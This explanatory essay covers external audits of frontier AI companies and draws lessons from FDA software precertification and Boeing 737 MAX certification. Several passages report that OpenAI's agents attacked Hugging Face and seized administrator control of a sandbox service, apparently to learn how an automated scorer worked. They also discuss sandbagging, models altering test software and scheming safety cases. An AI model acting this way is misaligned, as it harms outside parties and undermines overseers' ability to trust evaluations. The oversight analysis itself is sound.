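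Competition is harder to address, since a careful company may fall behind a careless one. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that the whole industry agree on capability thresholds, and that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building systems that cross them. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards. Anthropic has also accepted a six-week delay before starting the initial training of new frontier models, though it said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents.

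OpenAI's proposed thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers can calculate it during training, so it suits an early check. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are difficult to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The Greek outlet InfoCom adds in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, and that the company did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

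### Transitions that outsiders cannot see

Everyone can see a public release, but a company can start a training run, connect a model to a new service or give it to its engineers without anyone outside knowing. A rule that requires a check at each of these points therefore depends on the company to report when it reaches one. The public first heard of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until four days later. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, outsiders might never have heard about it.

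Examining companies regularly avoids some of this dependence. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan for periodic assessments of each company's overall risk of losing control of its AI systems, whatever models it had released. Examiners could ask what the company had trained and used since their last visit, and compare the answers with records that nobody can alter. Evaluators working permanently inside the company could learn of a new training run sooner. Legal duties cover some internal use, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which follows Californian and EU law, applies to internal deployment only where a model might get round oversight.

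Access does not guarantee a full picture. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the July investigation, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR was free to indicate whether anything important was missing, and it stated that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

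The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

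## Assessing the organisation

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, investigating seven agreed questions about one incident. An audit of the whole organisation would also ask how the company decides what to train, who can stop a run, where warnings go and whether its public account of its safety work is accurate. Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed regular audits of this kind for all frontier developers. Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, which promotes such audits. His co-authors include staff of METR, the evaluation group Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions, all of which could take on some of the work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in the full sense they proposed did not yet exist, so the procedure below is mostly a plan.

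### From the contract to the repairs

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, hires an auditor. They first agree on the scope. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage of assets such as model weights, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. For each risk, the auditor checks whether Larkfield's claims are true and compares its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The law and industry practice are included because a company that promises very little can easily keep its promises. The auditor can widen the scope if something unexpected turns up.

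Larkfield will worry about its secrets, so the auditors might work on its premises or on monitored laptops, and only some of them might see the most sensitive material. Companies make similar arrangements when they open their records to a possible buyer. If Larkfield withholds something without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it, a practice that Brundage and colleagues take from financial auditing.

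The auditors then read safety cases, release checklists, incident reports, board minutes and records of who approved what. They also need to know who wrote each document and what that person stood to gain from it. Interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff help show whether people follow the written rules. Larkfield's policy might require the head of safety to review every release, while her staff explain that she usually gets the test results the night before the launch.

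The auditors can't check every system and decision, so they take samples. They rerun some of Larkfield's own tests and follow some of its decisions from the first evidence to the final approval. Suppose Larkfield made 200 release decisions in a year and skipped the required review for ten of them. A random sample of 20 decisions has a 66% chance of including at least one of the ten. If Larkfield skipped only one review, the chance falls to 10%. Sampling is therefore much more likely to detect repeated lapses than a single one, though a single lapse might be enough to cause a disaster. The auditors also have to choose the sample themselves, since Larkfield could otherwise leave out unfavourable decisions.

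Before the auditors finish their report, Larkfield can correct factual errors and reply to criticisms, and the auditors record its replies. The board and the executives concerned get the full report. The public gets a summary, which the auditors confirm is fair.

Larkfield can also repair faults before the summary is published. Brundage and colleagues draw here on penetration testing, in which hired hackers attack a company's systems, report the weaknesses they find and often test again after the company has fixed them. This gets problems fixed, but the published summary may then describe the company in a better state than the auditors first found it. Readers would learn more if the summary also listed the faults Larkfield had repaired.

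### Models, hardware and governance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine three areas. The first is all the models and systems that Larkfield uses or is developing, such as the customer variants, the coding agent, the filters and the security software that protects them. The second is computing hardware, which covers how many chips Larkfield has, who can get access to them and what they are used for. The third is governance, which covers who makes decisions, how the company responds to incidents and what its safety culture is like.

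Auditing a company's hardware can reveal activity that nobody mentioned. If Larkfield has 10,000 chips, they can supply 87.6 million chip-hours a year. Suppose its records of training, research and customer use add up to 80 million. The missing 7.6 million could run every chip for about a month. The chips may have been idle, or Larkfield might have lost track of some experiments or hidden a training run. This accounting is technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors doing lighter audits to accept the company's figures without checking them.

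Evidence from one area can fill gaps in another. An interview might reveal that the coding agent exists, computing records would show how heavily staff use it, and tests would show what it can do. The auditors' findings about governance also affect how far they can trust the other evidence. If Larkfield promotes people for launching on time, a product manager's glowing safety assessment deserves less weight.

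### Judging the whole by a part

Brundage and colleagues warn against the abstraction error, in which auditors are right about everything they examine but wrong about the company.

Portfolio blindness means judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. An auditor could have made this mistake with OpenAI in July by examining only ChatGPT. The audit could have been thorough, favourable and accurate without covering the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

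Boundary mismatch is a similar mistake about security. Larkfield may protect its public service well, with strict logins, limits on how many requests each customer can send and a team that watches for abuse. These measures don't protect the weights, which may be on a server where dozens of researchers can copy them. Anyone who steals them can run the model without Larkfield's filters or monitoring. Brundage and colleagues write that at least two frontier AI companies have lost research secrets to theft, and they think there are probably many more cases the public doesn't know about.

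They list two further forms, configuration drift and the assumption that safe parts make a safe whole, and conclude that the company is the best level for forming confident judgements. That seems right for judgements about a company's overall risk. But an organisational audit can also encourage the reverse mistake. A hospital might treat a good verdict on Larkfield as a verdict on the particular model it wants to buy.

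### Four levels of assurance

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade audits by how much the auditors have to take on trust. The dates and costs below are January 2026 estimates by Brundage and colleagues, who describe the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What the auditors can see | Feasibility | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with filters on or off, and a limited set of documents about it | Already achievable | $300,000–$600,000 |
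| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the inner workings of one or more systems, samples of training and test logs, computing and decision records, and staff from several departments | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full workings of every model, and any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Possibly early 2027, after large investments | Several million dollars a year |
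| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same as AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips themselves and surprise inspections | Possibly late 2027, after large investments | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit covers one system, even though the auditors may interview managers and look at an organisation chart. The only exception is a company that does almost nothing besides develop that system. In an AAL-1 audit of Larkfield's flagship, the auditors could report that the release committee had reviewed the flagship's test results, but they could not establish that the committee reviews everything, and they would not cover the coding agent. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at this level. They acknowledge that such a light examination would not count as an audit under some standards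 in other fields.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. A developer could therefore meet the minimum and advertise itself as audited even though no outsider had looked at most of what it does, so they want every report to state its level.

At AAL-2, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. They look for sandbagging and check that the model customers use is the one they examined. They can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but would probably miss a well-hidden training run. An AAL-3 audit should uncover most concealment if the monitoring works and at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. AAL-4 is for situations in which people expect the company to cheat whenever it can, such as under a possible agreement between the United States and China on safety standards. At this level,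 auditors would offer rewards to whistleblowers and take some chips apart to look for tampering.

### Whether tests of the product are enough

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues directly for examining the organisation in its third counter-case, which claims that developers of systems capable of severe harm cannot justify deployment by product assurance (evidence about the system itself) alone. The reviewers describe four ways a safety case built only on such evidence can fail, and consider any one of them enough to undermine confidence.

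**Change control.** Developers keep updating models between major releases, and test results for one version can't be relied on for the next unless the company controls its changes and retests whatever they might affect. The reviewers cite CrowdStrike's faulty update as a case where a later change made a validated product harmful. A developer could partly address this problem with more evidence about the product, by testing each version and using secure hardware to prove which one is running. But only an examination of the company's process can show that someone carries out those checks every time.

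Test software may contain mistakes, and a model that the company already uses internally might be able to alter it. The July incident illustrates this risk. OpenAI's agents took administrator control of a service that their sandbox relied on, and METR concluded that they did so mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. A test score cannot show that the scoring software is sound. But outside testers with their own equipment could reduce this risk considerably without auditing the whole company.

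**Governance.** Good test results don't guarantee that a company will keep supervising a model closely once supervision becomes expensive. DeepMind's safety case relied on continued supervision, since it assumed that people would oversee the model about as well as they oversee employees. DeepMind acknowledged that economic pressure could weaken oversight, but its safety case included no commitments or governance structures to prevent this. This is the hardest of the four objections to answer with more tests. It would be a weaker objection to a claim that a model is harmless however carelessly people use it.

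**Culture and competence.** The reviewers argue that a safety case is only as reliable as the people who produce and maintain it. Safety-critical industries require people in safety roles to prove their competence, and the reviewers know of no comparable framework for testing AI. DeepMind admitted that its human baselines were shaky and its thresholds somewhat arbitrary, and the reviewers think a competence process would have caught these weaknesses before anyone relied on the results. The admissions could equally be evidence of a healthy safety culture, since DeepMind's researchers noticed the weaknesses and published them.

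The objections about governance and change control show that tests alone cannot support a lasting claim about a dangerous system. They give much less reason to think that evidence about an organisation is reliable. For that, the reviewers mainly cite established practice in aviation, cars, nuclear power and medical devices, where companies never rely on product testing alone.

### Certificates and internal audit

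A company that doesn't want a full audit can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside certifier checks that the organisation has such a system and follows it. Kim and colleagues group the standard with guidance that organisations use mainly to govern themselves, and argue that outside assessment does more to earn trust.

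A certifier could confirm that Larkfield assesses risks before each release, makes someone responsible for dealing with them and reviews whether the process works. This would help a customer who feared Larkfield had no process at all. But the standard sets requirements for managing AI and doesn't limit what a model can do. Larkfield could hold a valid certificate and still sell a model that writes attack code for skilled users, if it had assessed that risk and decided to accept it. A certificate may also cover only part of a company's business, so customers need to check its scope.

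Another possibility is an internal audit function, a team that checks the company's controls on behalf of the board. It reports to the directors, which gives it some independence from the managers whose work it examines, and it should have access to all internal information. Listed companies, financial firms and public bodies routinely have one. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare what such a team could examine at an AI developer:

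| What the team examines | Cost | Disruption to releases | How fast findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, including dangerous abilities and refusals | High | High | Fast |
| The systems around it, including access controls, monitoring and protection of the weights | Medium | Medium | At a medium pace |
| Governance, including board oversight and release decisions | Low | Low | Slowly |
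| All three together | High | Medium | Slowly |

These ratings are judgements, but the reasons for them are plausible. Assessing a model requires scarce specialists and can delay a launch, and the findings go out of date as attackers invent new jailbreaks. Auditors who know ordinary computer security can do much of the work of assessing the surrounding systems. Assessing governance mostly involves reading documents and talking to people.

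In the table, governance audits cost the least and their findings last the longest, because committees and reporting lines change slowly. But the risks they deal with may be changing fast. A finding that the board receives a safety report every quarter can remain true while the models in those reports become much more dangerous. Gomez and colleagues also warn that governance can look sound on paper while the technical controls fail. Before its 2017 data breach, Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

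Employees who audit their own company know it well and can examine secrets without sending them outside, but the public may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent, but it has to receive sensitive data and may not know how the company really operates. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when necessary. They cite METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as an example of outsiders contributing with limited access. METR inspected little of the sensitive evidence directly and based its assurance mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions.

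Internal auditors usually examine high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues report that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three might appear between audits. They suggest adding continuous automated checks, as well as rapid reviews after incidents or sudden changes. These reviews can provide limited assurance within six to eight weeks.

Internal audit suits a board that wants to know about problems before anyone else does. Brundage and colleagues do not consider it independent enough to convince outsiders on its own.

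### Paperwork, culture and results

All these methods assume that a well-run organisation will produce safer systems, as Kim and colleagues openly say. Their method combines interviews with a scoring grid for good practice. They tried it on a tool that tags business documents and another that helps a public agency allocate housing aid, and found problems specific to each system. But they did not try to show that better processes cause better outcomes, which they say would take long-term studies across many fields.

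Financial auditing gives reasons for caution. Auditors failed to prevent the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, and Brundage and colleagues conclude that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has repeatedly found some of them inattentive to detail and too focused on ticking boxes. Many people also believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise only reasonable assurance.

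These cases show that an audited company can fail badly, but not how often audits prevent failures, because a fraud that an auditor deters never becomes a scandal. To measure how well audits predict outcomes, researchers would have to compare later incidents at companies with good and bad audit results. That will be difficult for frontier AI because there are few companies and, if things go well, there will be few disasters to compare.

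Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would give an answer sooner. If two teams examined Larkfield and disagreed about whether its release process was adequate, at least one of them would be wrong. Agreement would be more reassuring, though both teams could have missed the same thing.

Culture is particularly hard to assess because employees can behave differently while auditors are watching. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier AI company's safety culture. Safety researchers use a rough scale from "pathological" organisations, where people deny problems and blame one another, to "generative" ones, where staff actively look for hidden faults. Placing a company on this scale takes judgement, but auditors can collect some evidence, such as staff surveys.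 In internal surveys at Boeing, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the US aviation regulator reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

Past security alerts may be just as informative. An auditor could take every serious one from the past year and find out how long staff took to respond, who decided it was harmless and whether that person was right. An auditor who did this at OpenAI in early July would have found the alert of 27 June, when on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the hacking evaluation. The auditor would still have had to recognise that the advice was mistaken.

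### Who pays the auditor

The audited company usually chooses and pays its auditors, who may hesitate to report bad news because they hope for more work. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen had a large client to lose, and it was also auditing work it had helped design. Companies that test AI have another reason to soften their criticism, because they depend on developers for access to the next model.

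Brundage and colleagues propose several protections. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and people who move between developers and auditing firms should wait before working on their former employer or client. Auditing firms should keep audits strictly separate from consulting and disclose their financial ties. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. The lead auditor might also have to sign the report personally, which improved results in financial auditing.

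Limiting how much an auditor earns from one client will be more difficult. In other fields, a firm's independence often comes into question when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. There may not be enough frontier developers to support more than one or two such firms. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take on other kinds of client.

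It would be better still if someone other than the audited company paid, as AAL-3 would require. The money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-risk sectors or a levy on the whole industry. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer loses no more than the limit of its policy, so it may take less interest in the largest disasters. Brundage and colleagues say there is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, and recommend more research rather than any one of them.

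One proposal would create a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would set standards, inspect audits, sometimes have a second team repeat an audit, and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could share the power to appoint and remove them, to stop AI companies or auditors from gaining control of it.

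Outside assessments cannot work without enough qualified people. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised groups and public institutes assessing the safety of frontier AI probably had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. METR had between 21 and 50, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics to help, and believe the field could soon provide the lower levels of assurance widely. If every frontier developer asked for the highest level at once, there would not be enough auditors.

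## Organisational approval in medical software and aviation

A regulator without enough qualified staff can examine a company once and then look less closely at each of its products. It can also let the company's employees do some of the examining. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, tested the first approach on makers of medical software between 2017 and 2022. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has used the second for decades, including when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, two of which crashed within five months.

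### Appraising the company that writes the software

Software can itself be a medical device, such as an app that detects irregular heart rhythms. Developers typically change it every few weeks or months, which the FDA thought too fast for rules written for hardware. The FDA's working model for a *Software Precertification Program* (2019) proposed to assess the developer first. A company that did well could sell some products without prior review and get a shorter review for the rest, while the FDA monitored how they performed in use.

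The FDA called this assessment an excellence appraisal. It covered five principles: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture, meaning that the company looks for problems before customers complain. In a mid-2019 update, the FDA described three- or four-day appraisals by teams that included experts in software, clinical practice, product review, compliance and business operations. The teams followed selected products through development and asked staff to show how they used their own measurements. For example, a company might count the bugs that returned after an update, because a rising count would suggest that its update process needed attention.

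Each company chose the measurements that it thought best demonstrated its excellence, and decided which part of its business to put forward. Letting companies choose the part makes sense for a conglomerate whose divisions have little in common, but it would also let a company offer its best division and leave out a worse one. The working model stated that an appraisal was not an audit.

The FDA planned two levels. Level 1 would let companies with a limited track record sell certain lower-risk software without review. Level 2 would let companies with a proven record also sell certain moderate-risk software without review. Everything else would get a streamlined review.

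In an ordinary review of the heart-rhythm app, the FDA would read evidence that the app works and documents on how the company writes, tests and changes its code. A streamlined review would keep the clinical results, the hazard analysis and the app's own cybersecurity. It would drop the documents that mainly show a sound development process, because the appraisers would already have examined that process. Later minor changes would need no review, even for software that diagnoses or treats critical conditions. A merger, a major reorganisation or a recurring safety problem could bring the appraisers back.

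### Mock packages beside ordinary reviews

Before relying on this system, the FDA wanted to know whether it gave reviewers as good a basis for a decision as the existing system did. Its test plan, also titled *Software Precertification Program* (2019), described two kinds of test.

The retrospective test used products that the FDA had already reviewed. Staff combined the product-specific parts of each old submission with a summary of an excellence appraisal and gave the package to experienced reviewers, who generally reported that they could reach a decision from it. However, staff had mocked up the appraisal summary from visits to the pilot companies and public comments. The test therefore showed that reviewers would accept a document of this kind, but not that a real appraisal would give them accurate information about a particular developer or that their decisions would be right.

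The prospective test was better designed. Companies about to submit new software volunteered for an appraisal and also sent the FDA a full submission. Staff masked the parts that the appraisal was supposed to replace, and a separate team tried to decide from what remained. If the team found a gap, it could ask to see a particular masked item, and each request would identify something the appraisal had failed to supply. The FDA always based its official decision on the full submission, so patients did not depend on an untried method.

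The FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reports that reviewers found the appraisal information useful as context, but thought it essential to have the documents connecting a product's clinical evidence, intended use and performance. Reviewers differed in which masked items they needed to reach a result comparable to an ordinary review. The FDA was still investigating whether the products, the appraisals or the reviewers themselves caused these differences.

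The plan for deciding when to stop testing was weak because the FDA would consider the model confirmed once several submissions in a row had required no changes to it. A method can be stable and still make the same mistake every time. The comparison with ordinary reviews would have caught some of these mistakes, but not those that both methods shared.

### What the pilot found

The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), explains why the tests made little progress. Only nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche, because a paperwork law requires federal agencies to get permission from the White House budget office before putting identical questions to ten or more people or companies.

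Few of their products were eligible. The FDA had to use its De Novo process, which is for new types of device with no equivalent on the market. When the agency authorises such a device, it sets special controls that also apply to later devices of the same type from any manufacturer. The pilot was trying to attach conditions to a company, but under these rules the FDA could not make them depend on Apple having passed an appraisal without also affecting Apple's competitors.

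The FDA also could not require participants to share more than existing law did. They volunteered a lot of information, but in different forms, and the agency struggled to turn it into a method that gave consistent results. This was partly because it began the appraisals without set criteria, to avoid fixing the design too early, and the findings were too vague to support regulatory decisions. It eventually collected 250 indicators and measurements and sorted the common ones into nine groups, such as complaints, defects and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version).

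One of the more useful findings was that appraisal summaries of medium length worked worst. A brief statement that the company had passed worked reasonably well, provided that nobody expected reviewers to look behind it, and so did a detailed report that they could examine in depth. Medium-length summaries raised doubts without giving enough detail to resolve them, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* (Lenz, 2022) points out that a detailed report might take as much work to write as the documents it was meant to replace. The public summaries that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI audits could also raise doubts they don't resolve if outsiders try to base decisions on them.

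The appraisals had some value. The FDA learned more about a company from measurements collected over time than from its written procedures, and it could use some information about a company's methods for several of its products. But the FDA concluded that an appraisal could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk devices. It needed to do more work before it could identify even low-risk devices that it would allow on the market based on an appraisal alone. It still thought appraisals could make individual reviews shorter and less frequent.

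### The legal verdict and the untested premise

The FDA decided that the approach was "not practical to implement" under its existing powers. Its web page *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* says that a new approach would require a change in the law.

Three senators raised doubts with the FDA early on about its authority to run the pilot and the scheme's ability to protect the public (Senator Warren's office, 2019). In *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022), the lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson said the FDA had wasted years on a programme it should have known it could not carry out. He preferred to let manufacturers get a protocol for future changes approved in advance, an idea that became law in December 2022 as the predetermined change control plan. Appraisals also favour established companies, which have years of records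 to show, over start-ups.

This evidence does not show whether well-run companies make safer medical software. According to the FDA's final report, a premise of the pilot was that rigorous processes, consistently applied, result in safe and effective products. In the test plan, the FDA hoped to find a strong correlation between the quality of an organisation and the quality of its individual products, but nine volunteer companies could not have provided much evidence. The pilot was aimed at companies with a strong culture of quality, so it had no group of badly run companies for comparison.

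Even with such a group, the numbers would have been too small. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of products from well-run companies need a serious recall, compared with 6% from badly run ones. That difference would matter a great deal to patients. But if researchers followed 20 products from badly run companies, there would be a 29% chance that none needed a recall (0.94^20). A proper study would need hundreds of products and several years.

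The pilot is therefore poor evidence against assessing organisations. It is better evidence on whether appraising an organisation can replace reviewing its products, because reviewers who had an appraisal still wanted to see how the product performed.

### Four approvals for an airliner

Aviation regulators approve both the company and the product. Before an airline can carry passengers on a new type of aircraft, the FAA or its delegates give at least four approvals.

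| Approval | What it covers | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design, including its flight tests and safety analyses | Evaluation of a model and the system around it |
| Production certificate | The manufacturer's factory and quality system, and whether they can keep producing aircraft that match the design | Assessment of how a developer controls changes and releases |
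| Airworthiness certificate | One particular aircraft, which must match the design and be safe to fly | Proof that the running system is the one that testers examined |
| Air carrier certificate | The airline, including its training, maintenance and management | Assessment of the company that deploys the system |

Each approval can catch problems that the others miss. A factory may leave bolts out of a well-designed aircraft, and an airline may fail to maintain a well-built one. Even after giving all four approvals, the FAA can order repairs or ground a fleet. The 737 MAX crashes began with the design, which the first approval covers. Boeing's employees did much of the checking for that approval on the FAA's behalf.

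### Employees who act for the regulator

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything in a new airliner, and manufacturers often know more about their own technology than the agency does. Its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme therefore lets approved companies do certification work on its behalf. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's ODA unit as an independent group that represents the agency within the company.

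Independence is difficult for people on the company's payroll. Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at manufacturers, and they reported directly to the agency. The ODA system, introduced in the 2000s, let Boeing choose the members of its unit and have them report to Boeing managers. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, a few dozen FAA staff were overseeing about 1,500 people in the unit by the time of the crashes. Financial dependence causes similar trouble for outside auditors, but the unit's members also had their promotions and daily working relationships at stake.

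The rules for changed designs reduced the work further. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and in 2017 it approved the MAX as an amendment to that certificate. A manufacturer has to show that the parts it changes, and the areas affected by them, meet current standards, but other parts can continue to meet older ones. The manufacturer can also ask for exceptions where meeting a new standard would be impractical or would add little to safety. Boeing obtained an exception to a newer rule on how an aircraft alerts its crew to problems.

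This approach is reasonable because decades of safe flying are strong evidence that a part is safe, and a complete redesign could introduce new faults. However, that evidence comes from the part working alongside the old parts, and may not apply once those have changed. The rules also direct attention to one change at a time, so an examiner can approve every change without considering the aircraft as a whole.

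### How the faulty system passed

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The original version worked only at high speed, could move the tail by just 0.6 degrees, and needed signals from two kinds of sensor before it acted.

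In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The new version could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as before, and could do so repeatedly. It no longer needed a second kind of signal, so one faulty sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air could set it off.

Boeing's safety analysis rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, two steps below "catastrophic". FAA guidance lets major failures occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, whereas catastrophic ones must be about 10,000 times rarer and must never result from a single fault. The lower rating made it acceptable to rely on one sensor. Boeing based that rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds.

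The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption by simulating the unwanted movement of the tail, but not the faulty sensor that might cause it. In a real failure, the same sensor would also set off several other warnings, and the crew would have to make sense of them all at once. According to a US House committee's final report in 2020, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic.

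The FAA was poorly placed to notice any of this. The inspector general reported in 2020 that the agency had at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Boeing did not send the FAA any certification documents describing the more powerful version of MCAS. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not.

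The House committee found that some of this silence was deliberate. In 2013 Boeing staff had discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and more pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed with the plan, and the committee found no evidence that the employee told the agency. Training mattered commercially because Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator time to move to the MAX. In a $2.5 billion settlement with US prosecutors in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training standards. The manuals and training that airlines received did not explain MCAS.

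On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave a reading 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea near Jakarta. Indonesia's investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. Given those assumptions, MCAS's reliance on one sensor had met the certification requirements.

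They concluded that FAA engineers using the same guidelines might have made the same mistake, which complicates the case against delegation. A committee of experts appointed by the US Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective, and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, was more critical. It found in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, and that nobody had submitted an assessment of MCAS as a complete function. It also found that the process did not adequately cover the combined effects of many changes.

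The second view seems better supported. A better-informed FAA might still have accepted the assumption about pilots, but it could at least have questioned a system four times as powerful as the one it had been shown. A Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the approval process gave the company no strong reason to pass that question on to the FAA.

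No check of individual aircraft would have helped, because each MAX that crashed had been built with MCAS as Boeing had designed it.

### Four months between the crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to handle an unwanted movement of the tail. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

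An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading. The two accidents killed 346 people (Travel Extra, *US FAA to allow Boeing self certify ALL of its B737 MAX*). The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, later than many other countries, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

By then the FAA knew from the first crash that a trained crew could fail to respond as Boeing had assumed. The original approval had relied on that assumption. The agency could have grounded the aircraft, but no rule required it to do so when an assumption behind an approval proved false.

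### The reforms of 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which deals quite directly with what went wrong:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can take control of a safety-critical function without a command from the crew, and how it might fail.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a new critical design feature before it delegates approval of that feature.
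- The FAA approves the individual members of an ODA unit, and managers who interfere with their work can face penalties.
- The FAA has to work towards rules that examine a changed aircraft as a whole.

The Act kept delegation, since the FAA could not have replaced so many Boeing staff with its own. It also created a panel of experts to examine safety culture at companies with delegated powers. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees saw the company's safety culture differently. It also found that changes to the ODA unit had made retaliation against the unit's members harder but still possible.

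A month earlier, a panel had blown off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Accident investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to allow a repair, and nobody had recorded the removal, so nobody checked that the bolts had gone back in. The fault lay in the factory's production procedures, not in the approved design.

It also shows the limits of having the regulator do the final check itself. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) recounts that the FAA took over the approval of every individual MAX in 2019. The Alaska aircraft had therefore received its airworthiness certificate from the government. An inspector at the end of the production line could not see bolts hidden behind a cabin wall, and had no reason to look for them because the paperwork was missing.

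### Returning authority to Boeing

The FAA has since returned much of the authority it took from Boeing. It renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA had taken over certificates for the 787, a larger airliner, in 2022 because of production faults. On 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue the certificates for all aircraft of both types. By that summer the FAA had also raised the monthly limit on MAX production, which it imposed after the Alaska accident, from 38 to 47.

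The alternating weeks were a simple experiment, similar to the FDA's mock packages. Over eight months, the FAA saw "comparable production quality findings" from its own inspectors and Boeing's. This is reasonable evidence that Boeing's staff were not passing aircraft that the FAA would have stopped for common faults. But Boeing's staff knew that the agency was comparing results, and they may be less careful in a few years.

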